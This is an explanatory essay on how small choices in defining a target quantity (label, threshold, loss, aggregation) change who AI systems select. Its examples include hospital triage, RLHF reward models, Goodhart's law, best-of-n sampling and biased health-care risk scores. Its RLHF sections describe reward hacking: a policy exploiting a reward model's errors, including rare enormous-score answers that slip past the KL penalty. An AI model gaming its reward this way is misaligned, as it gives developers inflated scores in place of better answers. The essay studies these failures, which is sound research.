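# How sensitive AI objectives are to small choices in specifying the target quantity

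## What a target quantity is and how one gets chosen

Engineers build many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict a number, or to make a number as large as possible. A bank's model predicts the chance that a borrower will default. Developers train a chatbot to give answers that score highly on an estimate of human approval. Somebody has to define the number first, and the definition involves choices. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, note that even to define "default", a lender must choose how many months of missed payments count as one.

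Designers usually care about something nobody can measure directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Social scientists call this a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to computer scientists, who in their view tend to confuse the construct with whatever stands in for it in the data. The target quantity is the measurable stand-in that designers have a system predict or maximise. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants good employees. The employer might use past salary to measure quality, and then define past salary as average pay over the last three years. Both steps are choices, and a model trained on the result would carry over any pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, in those salaries.

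A specification is the full set of choices that define a target quantity. Often several specifications are defensible, and designers pick one because the data for it are already available. Replacing one defensible specification with another can change the resulting rankings, selections or behaviour a lot or not at all, and the size of that change is called specification sensitivity.

### From construct to decision

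In *Measurement as Bricolage*, a study of data scientists, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) devised a case that illustrates these choices. A hospital wants a model to help emergency-room staff decide which patients should get extra medical resources. The construct is "medical acuity", roughly how seriously ill a patient is. The hospital's database doesn't record acuity directly, so the designers must pick a label, the recorded outcome that serves as the target in the training data. Guerdan and colleagues offered five options: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency room within three days, death in hospital, a stay of twelve hours, and admission to intensive care within twelve hours. All five are related to illness but also have other causes. One participant remarked that a patient can spend twelve hours in the department because it is crowded or short of staff.

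Some of these labels contain further choices. Length of stay becomes a yes-or-no outcome only when somebody sets a threshold, and the hospital could as well have used eight hours. A return visit needs a horizon, the period over which outcomes count, and three days and a week are both reasonable. A badly chosen period can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Human Rights Watch in which Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up each claimant's wages over a rolling month. A person who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could then appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits because of it.

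The next choice is the loss, the formula for how much each kind of error counts against the model in training. One person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built an essay-scoring tool with a six-point scale, and had first optimised it for the accuracy measure most prominent in the literature. The resulting model almost never awarded a six. Some students made thirty or more attempts at an essay, trying for a perfect score, until the designer changed the measure.

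The hospital may also combine several labels instead of choosing one. It must then decide how much weight to give a predicted death relative to a predicted return visit. Designers can combine the outcomes before training, or train one model per outcome and combine the predictions afterwards. A participant from the health industry described the second approach as common there, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues report that many tools in criminal justice and human services also use it. If the hospital's doctors disagree about the weights, somebody must also pick an aggregation rule, which turns several criteria or several people's preferences into one score or ranking. The hospital might average the doctors' weights, or have each doctor rank the patients and count votes, and these procedures can put different patients first.

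Designers must also decide which inputs the model may use and which cases it should cover. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats these as separate decisions within "problem formulation", the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. The designers then fit a model to the records of past patients and use it to score new patients.

When a resource is limited, scores are usually turned into decisions by top-k selection, in which staff sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and give the resource to the first k. If the hospital has twenty places, the twenty highest-ranked patients get them. Only the order matters, so doubling every score or adding ten to each does not change who is selected. Because the number of places is fixed, each patient whom a new specification brings onto the list displaces another. Suppose, with invented numbers,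 that one place remains. Patient A has a 40% chance of admission to hospital and a 1% chance of dying there, while patient B has a 30% chance of admission and a 4% chance of dying. Even if both predictions are perfectly accurate, the place goes to A if the label is admission and to B if the label is death.

### The same choices in training a chatbot

Developers of language models want something like helpfulness, but there is no existing record of how helpful an answer is, so they ask people to judge. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides it into three steps.

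1. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good example answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. From their choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
3. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

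In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward model serves as the reward function, which scores the actions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000 in the third.

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, illustrates the second step with a real comparison. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. That preference is the label, but it does not show whether the person liked the answer because it was right, longer or cautious.

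To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine the constant.

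In the third step, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Because of this penalty, the scale of the scores matters in a way it does not for the hospital. Doubling every reward before this step has the same effect as halving β, so the policy will move further.

The hospital's choices also arise here, under other names. The horizon is normally a single response. Lambert notes that the standard set-up scores the whole answer at once and ends there, so it doesn't count what the answer does for the user a month later. Using the Bradley–Terry formula is a choice of loss. Annotators differ in what they like, so a developer who fits one scoring function to their pooled comparisons has chosen an aggregation rule, perhaps without realizing it.

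RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another language model judges the response against each criterion, and the results are combined into a single reward, so developers must again choose how much weight each criterion gets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that automatic checking can involve the same choice, because developers may also want to reward style or length and must then decide how much these count relative to correctness.

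### When a choice looks innocuous

Some targets are plainly controversial. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss universities that predict how large a discount would attract each applicant, and end up moving scholarship money from poor students to rich ones. A critic of that practice objects to the goal, however well the university measures it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure a construct that people understand in the same way from disagreements about what the construct is, which are disputes about values.

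A choice is innocuous-seeming if competent designers could have gone either way before seeing any results and the usual measures of accuracy do not separate the options. The second condition is often met because designers grade each model against its own label. If a hospital's model of death in hospital is right far more often than its model of return visits, this shows that the hospital's records predict deaths better than return visits, but not which of the two is the better stand-in for acuity. Passi and Barocas add that the test data normally come from the same labelling process as the training data. If police records miss some crimes, a model that predicts arrests can do very well on the test set and still be wrong about crime, and no performance figure will show the error.

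Jacobs and Wallach recommend other tests from the social sciences, which involve checking whether a measure gives the same result when repeated, covers the whole construct, and relates as expected to things outside the model. These tests can rule out bad targets. For example, they would help catch a health-care algorithm that predicts medical costs instead of medical need. But validity is a matter of degree, as Jacobs and Wallach insist, and several targets may pass.

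Specification sensitivity differs from two other problems. The first is that equally accurate models of the same label can disagree about individual patients, and this variation would remain even if everybody agreed on the label. The second is that a policy can exploit the flaws of a fixed target. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model optimised too hard may earn high scores from the reward model's mistakes without giving better answers. The penalty in the third step of RLHF exists largely to prevent this, but it does not help a developer choose between two reasonable reward models. Specification sensitivity can also be high without hard optimisation, for example when a hospital only sorts a list.

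### How practitioners settle on a target

There is little direct evidence on how people choose targets at work. Guerdan and colleagues consider Passi and Barocas's account the most detailed earlier one. One of the pair spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American company. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

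Everybody agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, so the team defined quality as the chance that a person could get financing. Dealers differ in whom they finance, so the team changed the target to the chance that a particular dealer would approve the person. But few dealers shared their decisions, and the team fell back on credit scores. It had these for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that different suppliers had drawn differently. The business analysts said that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances of financing, so the target became whether the score exceeded 500. This threshold also spared the data scientist most of the work of reconciling the ranges. The models did barely better than a coin flip on people near the cut-off, and the company eventually halted the work.

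Passi and Barocas call this a negotiated translation. The goal stayed the same, but the last version would have treated people differently from the first. The first version used dealers' decisions as the target, and most applicants would have gone to the dealer most likely to accept them. The last version used credit scores, and applicants below 500 might have gone to no dealer at all. Passi and Barocas do not think the first version is clearly fairer, since it also reproduces any prejudices the dealers have. Neither version went into use, so this comparison is based on reasoning about the two designs, and there is no count of the people affected.

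Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a wider group. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each. Participants first described how they had picked a target in a past project, then worked through an invented case. Those in health care got the emergency room case. Nearly all of those in education got a warning system for "at-risk" high-school students, with four possible labels: dropping out, low final grades, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion. The interviewers gave the frequency of each outcome and asked which would make a better or worse target. They then showed how well models predicted each outcome and asked again.

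Participants started from the data they had and tinkered, and rarely followed the textbook order of defining a construct, designing a measure and then collecting data. This is why the title borrows the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. They judged a candidate target by its validity, but also by how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost, and whether it would carry over to other sites. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance; one would not proceed below 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance. Participants were more flexible about validity, which they relaxed when the stakes seemed low or the alternative was expensive.

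One participant proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Another, who was modelling complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney disease after finding heart disease hard to predict. Kidney disease was easier to predict partly because its definition overlapped with the model's inputs. The participant accepted this overlap in a project meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried about it in a clinic. A third had a more valid measure of student "engagement", built from several outcomes, but dropped it because colleagues distrusted a number they could not interpret.

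The study drew its fifteen participants from the researchers' own professional networks in two fields, so it cannot establish how common any of this is. It also did not test whether a different target would have changed who got help. It does give a believable account of how teams choose between several workable targets. Predictability, cost and precedent strongly influence the choice, and none of the five criteria concerns how much the list of selected people would change with a different target.

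## Why closely correlated targets select different cases

The choice between two workable targets can matter even when they are highly correlated. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a whole population, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A hospital with twenty places needs to know whether both targets put the same twenty patients at the top, and a high correlation does not guarantee that they do.

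### How far the top groups overlap

Suppose 2,000 patients compete for the twenty places, so the hospital selects the top 1%. It can rank them by predicted cost of care or by predicted length of stay. Suppose also that both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that their correlation is 0.9. The top 1% on each target then starts at 2.33 standard deviations above the average.

Patients exactly at the top-1% cutoff for cost, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, average 0.9 × 2.33 ≈ 2.09 on length of stay. The standard deviation around that average is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, so only about 30% of them also reach 2.33 on length of stay. Of patients at 3.0 on cost, 80% do, but about two-thirds of the top 1% on cost lie between 2.33 and 2.70. Over the whole top 1%, the overlap is 54%, so about eleven of the 20 places would go to the same patients under either target, and the other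 nine would go to different people.

*The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) contains tables that give such overlaps. The tables show what share of the people a firm hires using a test will turn out to be satisfactory. When the share of applicants hired equals the share who would be satisfactory, this figure is the overlap between the top scorers on the test and the top performers on the job. The tables start at 5%, and the 1% column below extends the same calculation.

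| Correlation | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 24% | 32% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 50% | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 64% | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 73% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Even when two targets have a correlation of 0.99, the top 1% of cases they select overlap by only 85%. The overlap keeps falling as the selected share shrinks, and it approaches zero for any correlation below 1. Statisticians call this property zero tail dependence. *Why Gaussian Copulas Look Dense at Corners but Have Zero Tail Dependence* (Liu, 2025) discusses it.

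Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, so Taylor and Russell's table is only a guide. *Polygenic risk scores for cervical HPV infection, neoplasia and cancer* compares two genetic risk scores for women in the Estonian Biobank. The scores had a correlation of 0.76, and 1.9% of the women were in the top 5% on both, an overlap of 38%. The table gives a somewhat higher overlap, 44%, for a correlation of 0.75. In other data, the overlap can be higher than the table gives. A reader of Gregory Lewis's 2014 essay *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that different parts of the stock market can move almost independently in ordinary times and still crash together.

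Taylor and Russell thought employers undervalued tests with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, since even these pick far better than chance. The hospital's case partly supports them. Patients chosen by cost average 2.40 standard deviations above the mean on length of stay, and the best possible average for twenty places is 2.67, so the hospital gets 90% of the available gain on the target it did not use. For normal scores, this percentage always equals the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the choice of target therefore has only a small effect on the hospital's average result, but it still determines who gets nearly half of the places.

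### Opposite orderings within a group

A high correlation can also come almost entirely from differences between groups. In this invented example, six emergency-room patients have two predicted outcomes each.

| Patient | Complaint | Chance of admission | Chance of a twelve-hour stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor injury | 5% | 15% |
| B | Minor injury | 10% | 10% |
| C | Minor injury | 15% | 5% |
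| D | Chest pain | 70% | 80% |
| E | Chest pain | 75% | 75% |
| F | Chest pain | 80% | 70% |

Across all six patients the correlation is 0.97, because both targets separate chest pain from minor injuries. But the two targets rank patients with the same complaint in exactly opposite order. If the hospital has one place, it goes to F under admission and to D under length of stay. If the hospital has three places, they go to D, E and F under either target.

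The same thing happens in a milder form near any cutoff. Among the 2,000 patients, those between 2.33 and 2.70 on cost make up most of the selected group. Within this narrow band, the correlation between cost and length of stay is only about 0.2, because the patients barely differ on cost but still differ on everything else that affects how long they stay.

Earlier selection can even turn the relationship negative, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose nurses forward only patients whose two scores add up to a high total. Many of these patients will barely reach the total, and among them a high score on one target implies a low score on the other. Another reader of Lewis's essay offered the SAT, an American college admission test, as an illustration, but gave no data. Mathematics and verbal scores rise together across all students, but may be negatively correlated within a single college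 because it admits students with similar totals. This possibility is a reason to calculate the correlation among the cases that reach the final stage of selection, as well as among all applicants.

### Predicting the mean or the median

Designers can change a ranking by changing the loss, even if they keep the same label. When an outcome is uncertain, a model has to summarise the possibilities in one number, and the best number depends on the loss. Squared error is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean. Absolute error, which is proportional to the size of the miss, is lowest on average when the model predicts the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

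Suppose patient X has a 40% chance of costing $100,000 next year and will otherwise cost nothing, while patient Y will certainly cost $20,000. If the model predicts p thousand dollars for X, the expected squared error is 0.4(100 − p)² + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 40. The expected absolute error is 0.4(100 − p) + 0.6p = 40 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. Under either loss, the best prediction for Y is 20. A hospital that gives its one place to the patient with the highest predicted cost would therefore choose X if the model was trained with squared error and Y if it was trained with absolute error, even if both models' predictions were based on the true probabilities.

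The contrast is sharper when the outcome is yes or no. Squared error leads a model to predict the outcome's probability, whereas absolute error leads it to predict zero for everyone whose probability is below a half, so the hospital could not rank those patients against each other. Tax agencies face a related choice between ranking returns by the probability of underpaid tax and by the amount.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a mismatched loss can rank an uninformed forecaster above a well-informed one. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and scored three forecasters over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and always predicted the true mean for the day. An "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and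 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. If the statistician had predicted medians instead of means, the absolute error would have been 0.86.

Gneiting's simulation also contains a case where the choice of loss would not affect selection. The median was 0.455 times the mean on every day, so ranking the days by either number would give the same order. Switching from mean to median reorders cases only when some outcomes are more lopsided than others, as with X and Y.

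Habit seems to strongly influence which loss people use. Gneiting found that academic journals favoured squared error. In the three most recent business surveys he cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual outcome, and at most 10% used squared error. In his simulation, a forecaster does well on absolute percentage error by predicting a number barely above zero every day. He advises telling forecasters the loss in advance, or asking for a specific summary, such as the mean, and using a loss that matches it.

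Developers face a similar choice when they use a language model to grade answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, and developers have usually taken the most probable one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of the distribution consistently works better. The difference shrinks when the model reasons in writing before it scores, because it then often puts most of its probability on one score, making the mean and the most probable score nearly the same.

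### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

The further a case is above average on one target, the more its standing tends to drop on the other. If cost and length of stay have a correlation of 0.9, patients who are one standard deviation above average on cost are, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average on length of stay, a drop of 0.1. Patients who are four standard deviations above average on cost are, on average, 3.6 above on length of stay, a drop of 0.4.

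Lewis's essay explains why this happens even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal parts, and the two are independent. For every ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 at three. The ten will probably all be fairly ordinary in conscientiousness, but about eleven of the 500 will be at least two standard deviations above average in it, which makes them richer than a typical member of the ten. The richest person is therefore unlikely to be the most intelligent, even though intelligence increases wealth at every level.

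Lewis also considered another explanation, that too much of a helpful trait can be harmful. Very tall basketball players might lose agility, for example. He guessed that such trade-offs are common, but thought the divergence at the extremes was too widespread for them to explain all of it.

The two explanations correspond to two of the four forms of Goodhart's law that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

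- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the error in it. This is Lewis's main argument.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the proxy and the goal have a different relationship. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then need not make answers more informative.
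- In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the proxy.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, so they can arise when a hospital sorts a list. They also apply when neither target is the true goal, because a second defensible target can take the goal's place.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can correct for the expected error by pulling extreme scores towards the average. These claims are compatible. If the error is equally large for every case, the correction removes the overestimate but shrinks all scores by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The correction changes which cases are selected only if some scores are less reliable than others. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate,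 and *Embedded Agency* likens it to extrapolating beyond the data.

#### Light and heavy tails

The harm from regressional Goodhart depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a score U = V + X, where V is a case's value on the intended target and X is an independent error. They proved two results about the average V among cases with U above a threshold t. If X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and this tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, then the average V falls back to the population average as t rises. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit as t rises.

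A huge score can come from a huge error or from high value. With heavy tails, a single huge error is the more likely explanation, so the score carries almost no information about value. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the top scores and the goal can even become negatively correlated if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Normal errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. These theorems assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption, and the result then depends on how error and value are coupled as well as on the tails.

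For language models, the simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling. A developer generates n answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true quality of the winner as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where Q(u) is the average quality of answers at position u in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. As n grows, the formula puts nearly all its weight on the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still choose badly when n is large.

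Gui and colleagues then assume that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. With normal errors, quality keeps improving towards the limit as n grows. With exponential tails, quality levels off, and with heavy tails it eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer. If errors are largest for the worst answers, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice.

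Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a similar case. Suppose that correct answers have a higher average score than incorrect ones, but that the scores of incorrect answers vary more. Both sets of scores are normal. With few samples the higher average wins, and with many samples the greater spread wins. The changeover comes at roughly

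n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and the averages by 1, n* is about 7. If the averages differ by 2, it is about 3,000.

The optimisation method also matters. The penalty in RLHF limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can get round this penalty by behaving as before nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. As these answers become rarer and their scores higher, the average reward can stay large while the penalty approaches zero. Training would not necessarily find such a policy. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem, because n limits how far into the tail the developer can reach. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic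 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the average winning score grows no faster than a power of log n.

The evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the models' errors are light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six failures were in code generation. In the worst, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random.

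In a separate test on mathematics problems, a small change to the reward model's input also caused a failure. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and then barely changed. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and had dropped six points by 256. The prompt format also changed, so the missing question may not be the cause. A second reward model, from Skywork, kept improving up to 256 samples under both conditions.

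In Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of top scores, calculated from the scores alone, was a poor guide to where fewer samples would help. Checking the correctness of the top answers and measuring ordinary ranking accuracy were both very good guides. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes adjusting how strongly to optimise according to the shape of the score distribution's tail, but Gui and colleagues did not test that method.

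### When a change of target does little

The overlap between the cases that two targets select grows with the share selected. At a correlation of 0.9, it rises from 54% for the top 1% to 86% for the top half. The number of people affected can still grow because there are more places. Changing the target would send about nine places to different people if there were 20 places for 2,000 patients, and about 140 if there were 1,000.

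A large enough gap between scores at the cutoff guarantees that changing the target won't change the selection. Suppose two targets never differ by more than d for any patient, and the last patient selected is more than 2d ahead of the first one left out. Changing the target can lower the selected patient's score by at most d and raise the other's by at most d, so the same people get the places. Among the six emergency-room patients, the two chances never differ by more than 10 points, so a gap of more than 20 is enough. The third patient's chance of admission is 55 points higher than the fourth's, which is why the choice of target made no difference with three places.

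Weak optimisation also makes correlated targets more likely to select the same case. If a developer samples only two answers and keeps the better one, two normally distributed targets with a correlation of 0.9 will select the same answer 86% of the time. They are much less likely to share a top case when there are many to choose from. In a simulation by one of Lewis's readers, the correlation had to exceed about 0.95 before the top case on one variable was usually the top case on the other.

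## Choosing the label in health care, policing and child welfare

American hospitals have faced this problem when choosing patients for care-management programmes. Many hospitals run these programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. Places are expensive and scarce, so hospitals rely on commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

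### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

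The algorithm was meant to measure health need, but its label was spending. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the cutoff.

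Judged by its own label, the tool was close to unbiased. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. If R is the score, the two findings are

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, White]

E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, White].

Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everybody in the data had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients struggle to reach a doctor because of transport, work or child care. Race may also matter directly, through doctors' perceptions or patients' distrust. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery,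 and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Given this gap in spending, a model that predicts spending accurately has to underestimate Black patients' needs, and better accuracy would not have helped.

### How many places depend on the label

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated who would be on the list if Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Starting from the tool's top 3%, they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin had the same number of conditions. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They trained no new model and used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows when it allocates places. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

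A separate experiment comes closer to such a forecast. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
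|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The baseline here is 14.1% rather than 17.7% because the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's patients, while the manufacturer had used national data. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar. This slightly overstates the similarity, since the group chosen by conditions accounts for two-fifths more illness than the group chosen by cost. Still, the Black share changes far more than any measure of performance, almost doubling. Because it rises by 12.6 percentage points and the number of places is fixed, at least 12.6% of places must have gone to different people. The actual figure is probably higher, because a new label can also replace one White patient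 with another.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had selected randomly among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the label with an index combining health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better predictor for a future version. They hoped other companies would follow, but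 predicting cost was then normal across the industry, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies.

### When more information makes a model worse

Spending has label bias, meaning the recorded label, Y′, differs systematically from the outcome people care about, Y. If Y′ were just Y plus random noise unrelated to anything else, the noise would average out over many cases, and a model trained on Y′ would still learn to predict Y. With label bias, the error depends on who people are or where they live.

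A developer who doubts a label may hope to compensate by giving the model more information about each person. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can backfire. Suppose a model already uses some features X, such as age and past arrests, and its developers consider adding another feature Z, such as neighbourhood. They train both versions to predict Y′. Adding Z changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome Y, by

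V − 2C.

V is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces the variance of the label among people with the same X. C is the average covariance, among people with the same X, between the larger model's prediction and the true outcome. Adding Z helps only if C is greater than V/2. If Z moves predictions in the wrong direction, C is negative, and the larger model is worse because V is never negative.

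For a single feature Z that enters the prediction linearly, the formula implies that developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. They should also leave it out if it affects the prediction but is uncorrelated with the true outcome. Even when the signs agree, including Z can do harm if its relationship with the true outcome is weak enough.

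A model that predicts arrests accurately can still rank people in the wrong order for crime. In an invented example, Ann lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood where 40% of offences lead to an arrest, and Bea lives in a lightly policed one where 20% do. People in both places commit five offences a year on average. Police arrested each woman twice last year, so Ann committed about five offences and Bea about ten. If offending tends to move halfway back to the average from one year to the next, Ann will commit about five offences this year and Bea about 7.5. At local arrest rates, that means about two arrests for Ann and 1.5 for Bea. A model given their neighbourhoods and past arrests will correctly rank Ann higher for arrests, but that ranking is wrong for crime because Bea will commit more offences. A model given only their past arrests will score them equally, which is a smaller error.

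The advice reverses if neighbourhood is strongly related to offending itself. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The records included later arrests but not undetected crimes, so the researchers simulated true offending under a range of assumptions. Models without neighbourhood predicted offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, while models with it did better when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Researchers cannot tell from the arrest records which assumption is true. A developer who tests the models only against later arrests will usually see a reason to include neighbourhood under either assumption.

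The health data, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues have also reanalysed, allow a firmer conclusion because they include measures of later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the smaller had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that could only predict cost could therefore have reduced the damage by leaving out the other 22 inputs.

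### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

Child-welfare agencies often cannot observe the outcome they care about, even in hindsight. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. According to a research review by the county's Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20.

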